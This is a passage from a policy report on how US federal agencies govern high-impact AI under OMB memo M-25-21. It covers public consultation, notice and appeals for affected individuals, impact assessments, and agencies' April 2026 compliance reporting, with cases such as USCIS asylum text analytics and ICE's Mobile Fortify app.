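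Under M-25-21, an agency can still consult its employees or their union about an AI system. Where the labor relations statute still applies, the agency may also have to bargain over the procedures for introducing a system and over arrangements for employees it harms. For example, management could decide to buy a tool that assigns cases, but a union could still seek to negotiate over notice, training, or how the tool's ratings affect appraisals. The project lead should check the agency's bargaining obligations before signing a contract, since the memo contains no reminder to do so.

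Consulting staff can also help find errors, since those who review AI outputs all day are likely to notice them before anyone else. They may hesitate to criticize a tool their manager has championed, but a union or an anonymous survey can gather criticism they would not voice in a meeting.

### Choosing a method

M-25-21 recommends four specific methods and allows any other that is transparent, meaningful, accessible and effective. Each hears from some people and misses others.

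| Method | Who it reaches | Who it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usability test, in which staff watch people use the system | A small number of claimants or employees, in detail | People whom the AI assesses but who never use it |
| General request for comment, such as a notice in the Federal Register | Companies, advocacy groups, academics and lawyers | Most people who have never heard of the Federal Register |
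| Customer survey after a transaction | People who finished the process | People who gave up, or whom the system screened out |
| Public hearing or meeting | People with strong views and time to attend | Shift workers, people who live far away, and anyone afraid to speak in front of officials |

Offering a second way to comment can fill some of these gaps. When OMB asked people in 2024 about their experiences of taking part in government decisions, it accepted answers through a simple online form as well as the official comment website, according to its *Methods and Leading Practices for Advancing Public Participation and Community Engagement*.

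The Paperwork Reduction Act can delay some of these methods, because an agency generally needs OMB's approval before it asks ten or more people outside the federal government the same questions within a year. Ordinary approval involves public notices of 60 and 30 days, so it takes at least three months. OMB can approve short, voluntary customer surveys much faster if the agency already has a general clearance for them.

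Open requests for comment and public meetings are normally exempt. A usability test in which staff observe people and talk with them freely is normally exempt too, though a fixed questionnaire at the end could require approval. Both memos advise agencies to ask OMB if they are unsure.

A survey's average score can hide a problem that affects few respondents, even when the response rate is high. Suppose the agency in the fraud example surveys all 400,000 claimants and 5 percent reply. Of the 20,000 replies, only about 100 would come from the 2,000 people whom the tool wrongly flagged in case A. If those 100 people rate the service 1 out of 5 and everyone else rates it 4, the average is 3.985. A manager who saw this rounded to 4.0 on a dashboard would not know that anything was wrong. If the agency surveyed only the 20,000 people with flagged claims, the same response rate would bring about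 1,000 replies, a tenth of them from people wrongly flagged.

Interviews can find problems with far fewer people. An agency can put the same questions to nine claimants without reaching the Act's threshold of ten. If it picks them at random from people it knows the tool wrongly flagged, the chance that a problem comes up at least once depends on how common the problem is:

- For a problem that affects 30 percent of them, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96 percent.
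- For a problem that affects 5 percent, it is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 percent.

This assumes that everyone who has the problem mentions it. Nine interviews are therefore good for finding common problems, but they cannot measure how common a problem is or rule out a rare one.

The timing of consultation matters as much as the method. Once an agency has signed a contract, changes that claimants want may cost extra or depend on the supplier. M-25-21 mentions feedback during design, development and use, so an agency that first opens a comment form after launch has missed two of the three stages.

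### How to tell whether consultation counted

The number of comments or meetings says little about their effect. An agency should be able to produce a short record for each use that answers these questions:

- When did it ask, and could it still change the design?
- Whom did it ask, and which affected groups did not answer?
- What did people tell it?
- What did it change, or why did it change nothing?
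- How did it tell the people who responded?

One entry might read: "Shelter staff reported in March that shared addresses set off flags. In April we stopped counting claims per address for registered shelters. Wrong flags at those addresses fell from 60 a month to 8." An entry explaining why the agency rejected a suggestion is just as useful to an auditor. M-25-21 requires agencies to document how they carry out the minimum practices but does not prescribe a record like this.

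OMB's response to the 2023 comments meets this standard fairly well, since it sets out requests, changes and refusals with reasons. However, it mostly refers to "some" or "a few" commenters, so readers often can't tell who asked for what. The AI Action Plan archive lets anyone read what each person or organization wrote, but it doesn't show which comments officials acted on.

In July 2019, the Justice Department published PATTERN, a tool that scores federal prisoners' risk of reoffending. The score affects whether prisoners can use credits toward earlier release. The department then consulted outside groups, some of which were worried about racial disparities. In January 2020, it announced a revised version that no longer used a prisoner's age at first conviction or whether the prisoner had surrendered voluntarily.

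The consultation changed the model, but a department review in December 2021 found that PATTERN still overpredicted reoffending among many Black, Hispanic and Asian people. The nonprofit research institute Data & Society cited criticism of the tool in its *Response to the Request for Comments* (2023), in urging OMB to keep such risk assessments on the list of presumed uses. People outside the department could identify doubtful inputs, but measuring the remaining disparity required data on what happened to prisoners after release.

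In another case, outside experts gave their views without being invited. In 2017, ICE looked for software to predict whether foreign visitors would contribute to society or commit crimes, and briefed potential contractors on the plan. That November, 54 experts in computing and related fields wrote to the Department of Homeland Security that no software could make these predictions reliably. ICE dropped the machine learning requirement in 2018. A spokeswoman said no ready-made product was good enough, so the letter may have been only part of the reason. ICE left no public record of the kind described above that would show how much the letter influenced the decision.

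### The dispute over a duty to consult

Advocates of a duty to consult argue that agencies need information only affected people have. OMB's *Broadening Participation and Engagement* (2025), a memo from the last weeks of the Biden administration, makes this case for government in general. According to the memo, consultation should make programs more responsive and efficient, and increase trust. Data & Society wanted public consultation to be mandatory for AI that affects rights. It regards consultation and impact assessments, used together, as among the best ways known to hold AI systems to account.

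A voluntary form also leaves reporting to the people least able to do it. Someone whose benefits have stopped must learn that AI was involved, find the form and explain what went wrong, all while managing without that income. M-25-21 makes this harder by dropping Young's requirement to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision. If few comments arrive, the agency may conclude that few people have a problem.

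The case for lighter feedback requirements starts with cost and delay. Stanford RegLab (2023), a research group that works with government agencies, told OMB that complex benefits systems affect millions of people and have been "challenging to modernize." Its comment praised the draft's balance between innovation and safeguards. The point about modernization is also relevant to consultation, because if a new tool would pay honest claimants sooner, delaying it for a three-month survey would harm them. Agencies could also waste effort consulting on systems whose faults engineers can find without it.

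People who respond to a consultation may not be typical of those affected, since organized groups and companies can write long comments and most claimants will not. In fraud detection and policing, disclosing too much detail about a system could help people evade it. And a duty to consult does not oblige an agency to act on the feedback. Under M-24-10, the agency decided whether the feedback meant that the AI would do more harm than good.

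Young's duty to consult, like the other minimum practices in M-24-10, applied for only four months, too short a time for experience to settle the dispute. But some of the objections apply more strongly to open comment periods than to consultation in general. An agency can choose whom to ask if volunteers are unrepresentative. When it cannot discuss a fraud model with suspects, it can talk to legal aid lawyers and former claimants without revealing the model's thresholds.

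Direct consultation can also take little staff time. If each interview takes five staff hours, including recruiting and writing up, nine interviews take 45 hours. That is about 2 percent of the 2,000 hours that the agency in the example needs every month to check its flags. A feedback form is probably enough for a tool that sorts an office's own documents, but 45 hours of interviews seems reasonable for one that can stop a person's income.

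## Notice, human review and appeals for individuals

Public feedback may improve a fraud tool for later claimants, but someone whose payment has already stopped needs a new decision on that payment. To get one, the claimant has to:

1. learn that AI played a part
2. learn what the AI's output was, and what information led to it
3. reach a person who has the power to change the result
4. get an answer while it can still help.

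M-25-21 requires agencies to offer human review and appeals, but not to tell people that AI was involved or what it found. That makes an appeal much less useful. Suppose an AI tool flags a woman in a homeless shelter because many claims share her address. If the agency tells her only that her payment is "on hold pending review," she has no reason to mention the shelter. She may send proof of income instead, which won't explain the flag to the official reading her appeal. If the agency had mentioned the address, a note from the shelter could have settled the matter in minutes.

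Many people will not appeal. In case A of the fraud example, reviewers accept 19,040 flags a month, of which 1,400 are wrong. If 2 percent of those claimants ask for another review, the agency receives about 380 requests. Even if all 380 came from people wrongly flagged and succeeded, more than 1,000 wrong flags would stand. As with feedback forms, a small number of appeals does not show that the tool is accurate.

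People may never suspect there is anything to appeal when a tool moves them down a waiting list or marks them for extra questioning, whereas a claimant at least notices when a payment doesn't arrive.

### What M-25-21 dropped

| Protection | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice that a service uses AI | Reasonable and timely notice to people who use the service and are likely to be affected, before the AI acts if feasible | No duty to notify individuals, though the public inventory remains |
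| Notice of a harmful decision | Agencies must notify people when AI use leads to an adverse decision about them, and include a contact and any right to appeal | None |
| Human review | Timely human consideration and a possible remedy, "where practicable" | "Timely human review" and a chance to appeal harmful effects, "when appropriate" |
| If an appeal is impossible | The agency must create another form of human oversight | No equivalent |
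| Opting out | A convenient way to choose a human alternative, where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, "when possible" |

Young's first protection applied to both rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, and the others to rights-impacting AI only. Vought's review clause covers all high-impact AI.

Young also said that an agency could explain a decision by describing the data behind it, the design of the AI and the wider process, as simply as possible and with more detail for riskier decisions. The agency did not have to reconstruct exactly how a model reached its output, which may be impossible. This guidance covered how to meet explanation duties that already existed in other law, and M-25-21 has no equivalent. The coalition letter that the ACLU published had asked OMB to retain the notices to people harmed.

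The review clause changed less. Both memos let agencies use an existing appeals process and warn against unnecessary burdens on the person appealing. But requiring review where "appropriate" rather than where "practicable" leaves more to the agency's judgment, because the agency decides whether it should offer a review and not just whether it can. Neither memo defines how quickly a "timely" review must happen.

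M-25-21 arguably still implies some notice, because agencies must "ensure" that affected individuals "have access" to review, and people can hardly have access to a review of something they don't know about. An agency could counter that OMB deleted an express duty to notify. Either way, M-25-21 does not stop agencies from sending the notices that M-24-10 required.

The qualifier "when appropriate" makes sense in some cases. The Labor Department's tool for removing personal information from records may not make any decisions that a person could appeal. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to help review colonoscopy results, and a patient who doubts a result needs a second doctor's opinion more than an appeal hearing.

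The opt-out was the most visible protection for the public. Dixon (2024), in *Initial Analysis of the new U.S. governance for Federal Agency use*, highlighted the White House's example of air travelers, who could refuse facial recognition without being delayed or losing their place in line. M-25-21 does not require agencies to offer that choice, though they still can, and other rules may sometimes require it.

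### Appeals in the agencies' inventories

In April 2026, the State Department's two remaining high-impact uses met some of the minimum practices, but FedScoop found no information about an established appeal process for either. The department may have had a process and failed to list it, but people affected by these tools still could not have learned from the inventory where to appeal. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* describes a similar gap in DHS's 2024 inventory, which included a question about appeals that often went unanswered.

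The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) answered "not applicable" when asked about an appeal process for "Answer Engine," a Transportation Security Administration screening tool. The tool went live on June 11, and DHS reclassified it as high-impact in July 2026. Bowman, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that the tool could lead to someone being denied travel or detained.

DHS's answer could be right if Answer Engine produces no output about particular travelers, because a use can be high-impact through its effect on public safety alone. If an officer relies on it when deciding whether to let someone board, the answer is hard to defend. DHS already runs a Traveler Redress Inquiry Program for people who have trouble at airports, and M-25-21 expressly allows an agency to adapt an existing process. That program could correct a record before the next trip, but it would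 not help a traveler whose flight leaves in 40 minutes. For that, TSA would need a supervisor at the checkpoint with the power to disregard the tool. (The missing appeal process for Mobile Fortify, a DHS facial recognition app, is part of the next section's account of the April deadline.)

### Asylum applicants who are not told of a flag

U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that decides many immigration applications, developed a tool to detect copied asylum claims. The tool scans the written narratives in applications for common language patterns, according to *Asylum Text Analytics (ATA)*, a description from ACT-IAC, a group that links government and the technology industry. Two matching accounts may mean that both applicants bought the same invented story, used the same interpreter, or fled the same attack.

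An applicant could often explain which it was, but only if an officer asked. USCIS training materials state that applicants are not told about a flag, according to Mackler, who draws on records that advocacy groups obtained through litigation. Officers also need special authorization to raise the AI's findings in an interview. An officer may therefore doubt an applicant's account because of a match that the applicant never gets to discuss. According to the same records, USCIS expanded the tool nationwide before the department had approved the legally required privacy assessment.

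Frankel (2025) points out in *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World* that an applicant whose asylum claim the agency labels frivolous also loses other rights.

Accounts differ on whether the tool is still running. Shah (2025) wrote in *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security’s AI Inventory* that DHS had shut it down by the end of 2024, while Mackler described it in the present tense in August 2026. Alma's *What Employers Should Know About USCIS’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* identifies a tool in the inventory called a "Sentence Similarity Model," which compares narratives and highlights patterns for officers. USCIS may have retired one system and kept its function under another name. Outsiders have struggled to find out more. Refugees International's *Harvard Law Clinic and Jenner & Block LLP Sue for Information* announced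 a lawsuit over a records request that had gone unanswered for two years.

A rule change in July 2026 made it more serious for asylum applicants not to be told about a flag. Applicants who came forward on their own used to have a right to an interview. According to MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organization that opposes the change, officers can now refer some of them to immigration court without one. These applicants still reach a person who can grant asylum, the immigration judge, but by then they are defending against deportation and may still not know about the flag.

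### What ordinary law adds

Removing a duty from an OMB memo does not remove duties under the Constitution or statutes. OMB made this point in 2024 to commenters who feared that waiving the memo's notice rule could also waive notice required by other law.

| Source of law | What it gives a person | Where it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constitutional due process | Notice and a chance to be heard before the government takes away a protected interest, such as benefits someone already receives. Courts weigh the stakes, the risk of error and the burden on the government | Many flags and rankings do not directly take away a protected interest |
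| Administrative appeals | A new decision by another official, and often a later appeal to a court | The file may omit the AI's output, and a decision can take months |
| Administrative Procedure Act | Brief reasons for a denial, and a court's power to set aside arbitrary decisions | Courts normally wait for the agency's final decision |
| Privacy Act | Access to one's own records and a way to correct them | It mainly protects citizens and permanent residents, and agencies can exempt many law enforcement records |

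Since 1988, the Privacy Act has also had rules on computer matching, in which an agency compares databases to check, for example, whether people who receive benefits also earn wages. Before cutting someone's benefits because of a match, the agency must generally verify the information independently, notify the person of its findings and allow time to contest them. These rules would cover a fraud tool that relies on such a match, but not one that only looks for unusual patterns within the agency's own files.

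Outside matching programs, individuals usually have to request notice themselves. OMB's *Privacy Act and Freedom of Information Act Regulations* (2023) notes that agencies must set up procedures for notifying individuals, but under the Act these procedures apply when a person asks about a records system by name. People who don't know that a tool exists will find it hard to name the records system behind it.

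The Freedom of Information Act is not a dependable substitute either. In *Amara Emuwa v. DHS* (2024), a federal appeals court let USCIS withhold the deliberative parts of asylum officers' recommendations on whether to grant a claim. The case did not concern an algorithm, but if an officer's suspicion began with a software match and appears only in those parts, the applicant may be unable to learn about the match.

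### *K.W. v. Armstrong*

The most useful court decision on these questions concerns an Idaho Medicaid program that pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. The state's health department used a formula to set each person's annual budget. Participants sued in 2012 after some budgets fell sharply. The department at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

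In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the department from cutting budgets without adequate notice. The department's letters had not properly explained why a person's budget was going down. In 2016, the trial court ruled that the budget formula violated due process because it produced arbitrary results. The participants' lawyer said the state had discarded about two-thirds of its records as faulty before building the formula. The court required the department to fix the formula and test it regularly. It also found the appeals process inadequate, partly because participants lacked clear standards for challenging a budget.

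The Idaho case shows what can go wrong when an agency relies on an existing appeals process without adapting it. Participants could ask a hearing officer for more money, but they could not show that the formula was wrong without seeing it. The formula was much simpler than a modern AI model.

The decision does not bind federal agencies, although the Constitution's due process guarantee applies to them too. It also concerned money that people depended on for care, which courts protect more strongly than a traveler's wish to avoid extra screening. The ruling on the formula took four years, and the earlier order on notices mattered a great deal because it protected people's budgets while the case continued.

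### The reasons for limiting notice and appeals

Telling a suspect about an investigation can ruin it. Young's memo accepted that immediate notice may therefore be inappropriate and suggested disclosure later, for example before a trial. This risk justifies delaying notice, but it is a weak reason to withhold it permanently once the agency has made its decision.

Agencies also worry that disclosure will teach people how to evade a tool. This is a real risk with copied asylum stories, since a dishonest preparer who knew the exact test could reword each one. But an officer can ask why two passages match without revealing how the software scores similarity. If USCIS bases a denial on unfavorable information that the applicant doesn't know about, its general rules on benefit applications already require it to disclose that information and allow a reply. An officer who treats the flag only as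 a lead may be able to avoid that duty, much as an agency can avoid M-25-21 by finding that an output is not a principal basis for a decision.

Duplicate appeals are a valid concern, because a claimant with separate appeals about the benefit and the AI could miss a deadline or receive conflicting answers. A single appeal is better if the official hearing it can see and reject the AI's output. The agency should also record which appeals involved the tool, because 40 successful appeals about shared addresses point to a fault that would not be visible in any single case. However, existing appeals do not help someone whom a tool has flagged but who has not yet received a decision that can be appealed.

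OMB rejected a more detailed notice requirement in 2024 because government decisions vary too much for a "one-size-fits-all" rule. That justifies letting agencies write different notices, as M-24-10 did, but not dropping notice altogether. The exceptions to the opt-out were easier to justify. M-24-10 excluded tools used solely for fraud, cybersecurity or criminal investigations, where guilty people would be the most likely to opt out. Chief AI officers could also waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or cause the agency undue hardship.

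Another objection is that human decisions can be just as opaque. Frankel notes that immigration judges, for example, rarely explain their bond decisions in writing, but replies that AI can still be a problem if it makes far more decisions, faster. The comparison also suggests that people deserve reasons for a harmful decision whether or not software was involved.

Better notice costs money. If clearer letters raised the share of claimants asking for review in case A from 2 to 10 percent, the agency would receive about 1,900 requests a month. At 30 minutes each, they would take about 950 hours, enough work for six full-time reviewers. The agency would avoid some of that work if the letter led people to send the right evidence the first time. For the woman in the shelter, the letter could read: "We stopped your March payment. A computer program flagged your claim because other claims use the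 same address, and a staff member agreed. If you live in a shelter or shared housing, send us a note from the manager. The person at the number below can restart your payment and will answer within five working days."

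## Documenting compliance and meeting the deadline

An agency that reviews every flag, interviews claimants and writes clear letters still needs records of that work to show an auditor. M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had applied the seven minimum practices to their high-impact uses of AI. After that, agencies had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply, unless it was an exempt pilot or had a waiver.

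### The papers, in order

The paperwork starts with an impact assessment, which an agency must complete before it deploys a high-impact use. Vought requires seven items in the assessment. The right-hand column shows what the agency in the fraud example might write.

| Item | What it must cover | Fraud example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and benefit | Metrics or qualitative analysis, compared with the existing process | Fraud found per 1,000 staff hours, with and without the tool |
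| Data and model | Where the data came from, whether it suits the purpose, and any information about legally protected groups | The tool learned from past investigations, which often targeted shared addresses |
| Potential impacts | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties of using the AI or not using it, and plans to reduce harm | Honest claimants may lose income while they wait for a review |
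| Reassessment | A schedule, and what happens after a significant modification | Every six months, and whenever the supplier changes the model |
| Costs | Direct costs and expected savings | License fees and 2,000 hours of review a month |
| Independent review | Concerns or gaps found by someone in the agency who took no part in development | "Nobody has tested whether staff catch wrong flags" |
| Risk acceptance | The signature of the official who accepts the risk | The head of the benefits program signs |

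The official must receive the independent reviewer's comments before signing. The reviewer cannot block the system. The official may sign even after reading that nobody has tested the staff, but the file will then show that the official knew this.

The independence rule is weak for systems that an agency buys. The manager who chose a supplier's tool may have had no part in developing it, and so could arguably serve as the reviewer. A privacy officer or statistician from outside the program would be a better choice.

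EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out that M-25-21 also omits Young's explicit requirement to assess differences in performance between demographic groups. An agency could describe the groups in its data without reporting whether the tool is wrong more often about one of them.

The agency needs to update the assessment during the system's life. Vought defines a significant modification as a change that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Using the fraud tool on a different benefit would probably qualify, even if nobody changed the code. The risk signature is separate from the security authorization that federal information systems already need, so an agency cannot substitute one for the other.

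The agency then adds the AI use to its inventory. The memo requires agencies to publish the inventory but not the impact assessment, so outsiders normally see only short answers about the assessment.

The last paper, the compliance plan, describes how the agency as a whole intends to comply. The latest plans were due six months before the April deadline, so they cannot show whether an agency met it. The main public evidence for that is the inventory.

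### Pilots and waivers

An agency that cannot finish the practices for a high-impact use has two lawful ways to keep the AI running.

| | Pilot exemption | Waiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it excuses | All seven practices, though the agency must apply them where practicable | One or more practices for a specific AI application or component |
| When it is available | The program is of limited scale and duration | Complying would, on balance, leave people less safe or their rights less secure, or would hold up critical agency work to an unacceptable degree |
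| Who approves it | The CAIO certifies that the pilot may go ahead | The CAIO, in writing, after a risk assessment specific to the system and its context |
| Choice for individuals | They can opt in and out when possible, with enough notice to decide | No separate provision |
| How long it lasts | No fixed limit | The CAIO must recertify it every year, reassess it after significant changes, and may revoke it at any time |
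| Who hears of it | The agency tracks the certification centrally | OMB, within 30 days of a grant or revocation, and the public through a summary |

The first ground for a waiver could apply in an emergency, such as a spreading wildfire. If a tool can predict which roads the fire will cut off, people could die while the agency spends two weeks on an impact assessment. The second ground is broader, because an agency can describe many kinds of delay as an impediment to its operations. The report to OMB must therefore include evidence as well as a justification. An agency with no active waivers must say so publicly.

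The pilot exemption excuses more and requires less disclosure. Vought does not define "limited", and the memo requires agencies to publish summaries of determinations and waivers but not of pilot certifications. An agency can set a clear limit by fixing the number of cases, the end date and the test for success in advance.

In the fraud example, one office might try the tool for three months on claims that produce 500 flags a month. If 10 percent of the 1,500 flags are wrong, the office could estimate that rate to within about 1.5 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,500)). The tool would also flag about 150 honest people, so the office should keep paying everyone flagged while it checks their claims.

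### What agencies reported in April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline and compared the answers with their inventories. The main results were:

| Agency | What it reported or published |
| --- | --- |
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses. Moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | Reported all practices in place for its one high-impact use, and had paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
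| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed monitoring in progress and no completed independent review |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot. The other two met some of the requirements |
| General Services Administration | Reported no terminations, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk |
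| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had not replied or posted an updated inventory when FedScoop published |

The VA's result is the most substantial because it covers far more systems than the others and shows that four uses were taken out of service. Labor had to cover only its tool for removing personal information. The absence of high-impact uses at the Small Business Administration may partly reflect how the agency classifies its AI uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general has since called for better classification.

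NASA's account conflicts with its inventory. The independent review is part of the impact assessment, so a use without that review does not comply. If the system was running, NASA should have stopped it or obtained a waiver for the review. The same applies to EPA's deployed use.

Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The CAIO had waived the independent review and reported the waiver to OMB. But the department classed the tool as not high-impact, so M-25-21 did not require the review.

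Waivers are scarce even though agencies did not always meet every requirement or switch off the systems that fell short, as the EPA entry shows. An agency that leaves a field marked "in progress" avoids the written risk assessment, the report to OMB and the public summary that come with a waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects waivers to become more common and thinks they could show "how risk management implementation is really going."

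DHS had the best excuse for being late, since a partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this, because agencies had known the deadline for a year. Anex-Ries added that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024. That point is fair for testing and impact assessments, which both memos require, but agencies did have to reclassify their systems under the new definition.

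### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, drew the most criticism of any DHS system. ICE officers use it on their phones to photograph someone's face or capture fingerprints without contact. The app sends the images to CBP's matching systems. DHS's inventory entry, *Mobile Fortify*, describes the purpose as confirming identities in the field when officers have limited information.

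ICE began using the app on May 20, 2025, less than seven weeks after Vought issued M-25-21. The memo requires an impact assessment before deployment, but it also gave agencies a year to document the required practices. Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants* criticizes ICE for launching the app without an assessment after the guidance took effect. DHS could answer that the memo does not limit the one-year grace period to older systems. That reading would have let any agency launch a tool and assess its risks months later, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to complete the assessment before deployment.

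By January 2026, officers had been using the app for eight months. FedScoop reported that ICE had not finished the impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. ICE was still developing its monitoring protocols and had no appropriate fail-safe and no appeal process. CBP reported "sufficient monitoring protocols" in its entry for the same app. Both entries could be accurate if CBP was monitoring the matching system and nobody was yet monitoring what ICE officers did with the matches.

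MeriTalk reported that DHS also said ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models behind the app. M-25-21 requires an agency without access to a model's code or data to test it another way, for example by submitting queries and checking the outputs. CBP or the supplier, NEC, may have tested the models, and DHS might rely on their work. But a test at a border checkpoint would not show how well the app handles a photograph taken on a dark street.

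In January 2026, 404 Media reported that the app had returned two different names for one woman during a single encounter. Her lawyers said both were wrong. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but monitoring should record cases like it.

A fail-safe for the app could be a simple rule that officers must check a match against any identity documents the person has. But according to Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, ICE officials said that an apparent match is "definitive" and that an officer may ignore a birth certificate. If officers follow that advice, a citizen whom the app misidentifies cannot correct the error on the spot and might be able to appeal only after being arrested.

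The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a separate privacy impact assessment on how a system collects, uses and shares personal information. In a letter published by EPIC (2025), a privacy organization, a coalition objected that ICE had not completed one specifically for the Mobile Fortify app. Mackler argues that DHS should suspend any system that lacks a completed, public privacy assessment, and that it could do so under existing law.

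EconoTimes reports that the latest inventory update, dated June 12, 2026, lists the app as still deployed and as high-impact. The answer on monitoring is now "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but the entry gives no monitoring results or accuracy rate. The update is probably the one DHS posted in July. FedScoop found that by then DHS had generally filled in the safeguard sections for its high-impact uses.

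Facial recognition for immigration enforcement is spreading to local police. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to give an app to potentially more than a thousand agencies. Some local police already had access by June, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). ICE's privacy office found that existing privacy paperwork was sufficient for the local-police app for up to three years, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*.

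That finding does not settle what M-25-21 requires. The memo covers AI used on an agency's behalf, which would include scans by local officers ICE has deputized. If the local app is a new use, it needs its own impact assessment. If it only extends Mobile Fortify, giving that tool to many more officers with different training looks like a significant modification, and ICE should reassess the risks.

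### The July 2026 update at DHS

DHS posted its revised inventory more than three months after the deadline. Apart from the reclassifications covered earlier, the main changes concerned whether systems were running at all:

| System | Change in July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Moved from deployed back to pilot, with its safeguard fields deleted |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | Moved from pre-deployment to deployed, with a start date of June 2025 |
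| Hurricane Score (ICE) | Retired, after first entering use in February 2019 |
| AI-assisted résumé screening (ICE) | Retired, after first entering use in January 2026 |
| FLIR 280 HD, which detects people in distress in the water (Coast Guard) | Retired. The earlier inventory called it a pilot, but it had operated since September 2024 |
| AskTSA, which sorted queries for human agents (Transportation Security Administration) | Entry deleted without explanation |

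The change to the license plate tool is the hardest to justify. DHS had listed the tool as operational since September 2025, and ICE did not explain how a system in use for months had become a pilot. Drivers whose plates it records can hardly opt out. The deleted fields had all read "in progress", so the public lost little information about actual safeguards. ICE may have deleted them because OMB's form requires those answers only for deployed uses. But the exemption still requires the minimum practices where practicable, and a blank entry does not show which ones ICE applied.

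The translation entry is more informative. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, praised it for naming the supplier, the risks and the steps to reduce them. The entry also revealed that a high-impact tool had been translating immigration interviews for a year while the public inventory listed the tool as not yet deployed.

An agency can comply by retiring a system. It is unclear whether the deadline caused ICE to retire the Hurricane Score and the résumé screener, since DHS did not answer FedScoop's questions before publication. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended. The résumé screener's January entry listed "pre-deployment testing" as still in progress, although the tool was already in use.

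The update gave the public more information than waiting for the next annual inventory would have, but it did not show what happened between April 3 and July. If DHS had completed the safeguards by the deadline, only its reporting was late. If it had not, the memo required it to stop using those systems in the meantime, and filling in the fields in July did not make their earlier use compliant.

### How to check an inventory entry

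An agency's website should have the inventory as a spreadsheet or web page. A reader who wants to know whether one system complies can work through it as follows:

1. **Save a dated copy.** Agencies replace old versions, and only a comparison of the January and July files shows which DHS safeguard fields disappeared.
2. **Search by identification number and purpose as well as by name.** Agencies rename and merge entries. DHS (2024) combined two cybersecurity uses, DHS-103 and DHS-105, into DHS-2403, so a missing number does not prove that a system has gone.
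3. **Look for the same tool under other offices.** ICE and CBP both listed Mobile Fortify, and their answers on monitoring differed.
4. **Compare the stage with the start date.** A "pilot" that began two years ago may have outgrown its exemption.
5. **Check the classification and its justification.** If the entry is "presumed high-impact but determined not", the agency should have published a reason.
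6. **Read the safeguard answers against the dates.** For a deployed high-impact use after April 3, 2026, "in progress" or a blank calls for a waiver or an explanation.
7. **Compare the description with outside evidence,** such as contracts, privacy assessments, court filings and user guides.
8. **Ask for the documents behind the answers.** The most useful are the impact assessment, the independent reviewer's comments and the test results. The signature should be later than the comments and earlier than the launch.

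An agency may refuse the last request or release only part of a document, but a request for the date of the risk signature is harder to deflect than a general question about whether the system is safe.

A completed field shows only that someone at the agency chose an answer. In the fraud example, the agency could truthfully report in both cases that it had trained its reviewers and was monitoring the tool, even though reviewers miss 1,400 wrong flags a month in case A and none in case B. Wirtschafter also saw variation in who fills out the DHS forms, so two offices may give different answers for similar safeguards.

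This helps explain two apparently conflicting verdicts on DHS. According to EconoTimes, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the administration's own minimal standards. EconoTimes says the verdicts differ partly because GAO looked at whether information was present, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether the public could use it to judge a system's risks.

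Agencies have some reason to keep answers short. Detailed test results could show a suspect how to avoid a match, and long narratives for hundreds of uses would take staff time. But an agency could publish an overall error rate, the date of the last test and the number of complaints without revealing much about how to evade the system, and readers would learn more from those than from another "yes".

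### What the inventories leave out

Readers cannot check AI tools that a public inventory omits. Mackler reports that internal records from May 2024 showed about 42 AI tools at ICE, while the public inventory listed 23. The gap is much smaller at CBP, where the same records showed 62 active systems and the public page now lists about 60.

The ICE gap does not prove that the agency wrongly hid 19 tools, because some may have been exempt and others may have shared an entry. DHS merged similar uses in its December 2024 inventory "to avoid flooding" it with closely related entries. But innocent explanations cannot account for every omission, since DHS's inspector general found 66 uses missing from mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov.

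The FBI has a similar gap. Its senior AI official said it had 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public inventory, according to FedScoop's *AI use case inventory*. The FBI may not be running every approved system, and it may have approved some after compiling the inventory. An agency could resolve much of the doubt by publishing how many uses it left out and the legal ground for omitting each group, without naming the tools.

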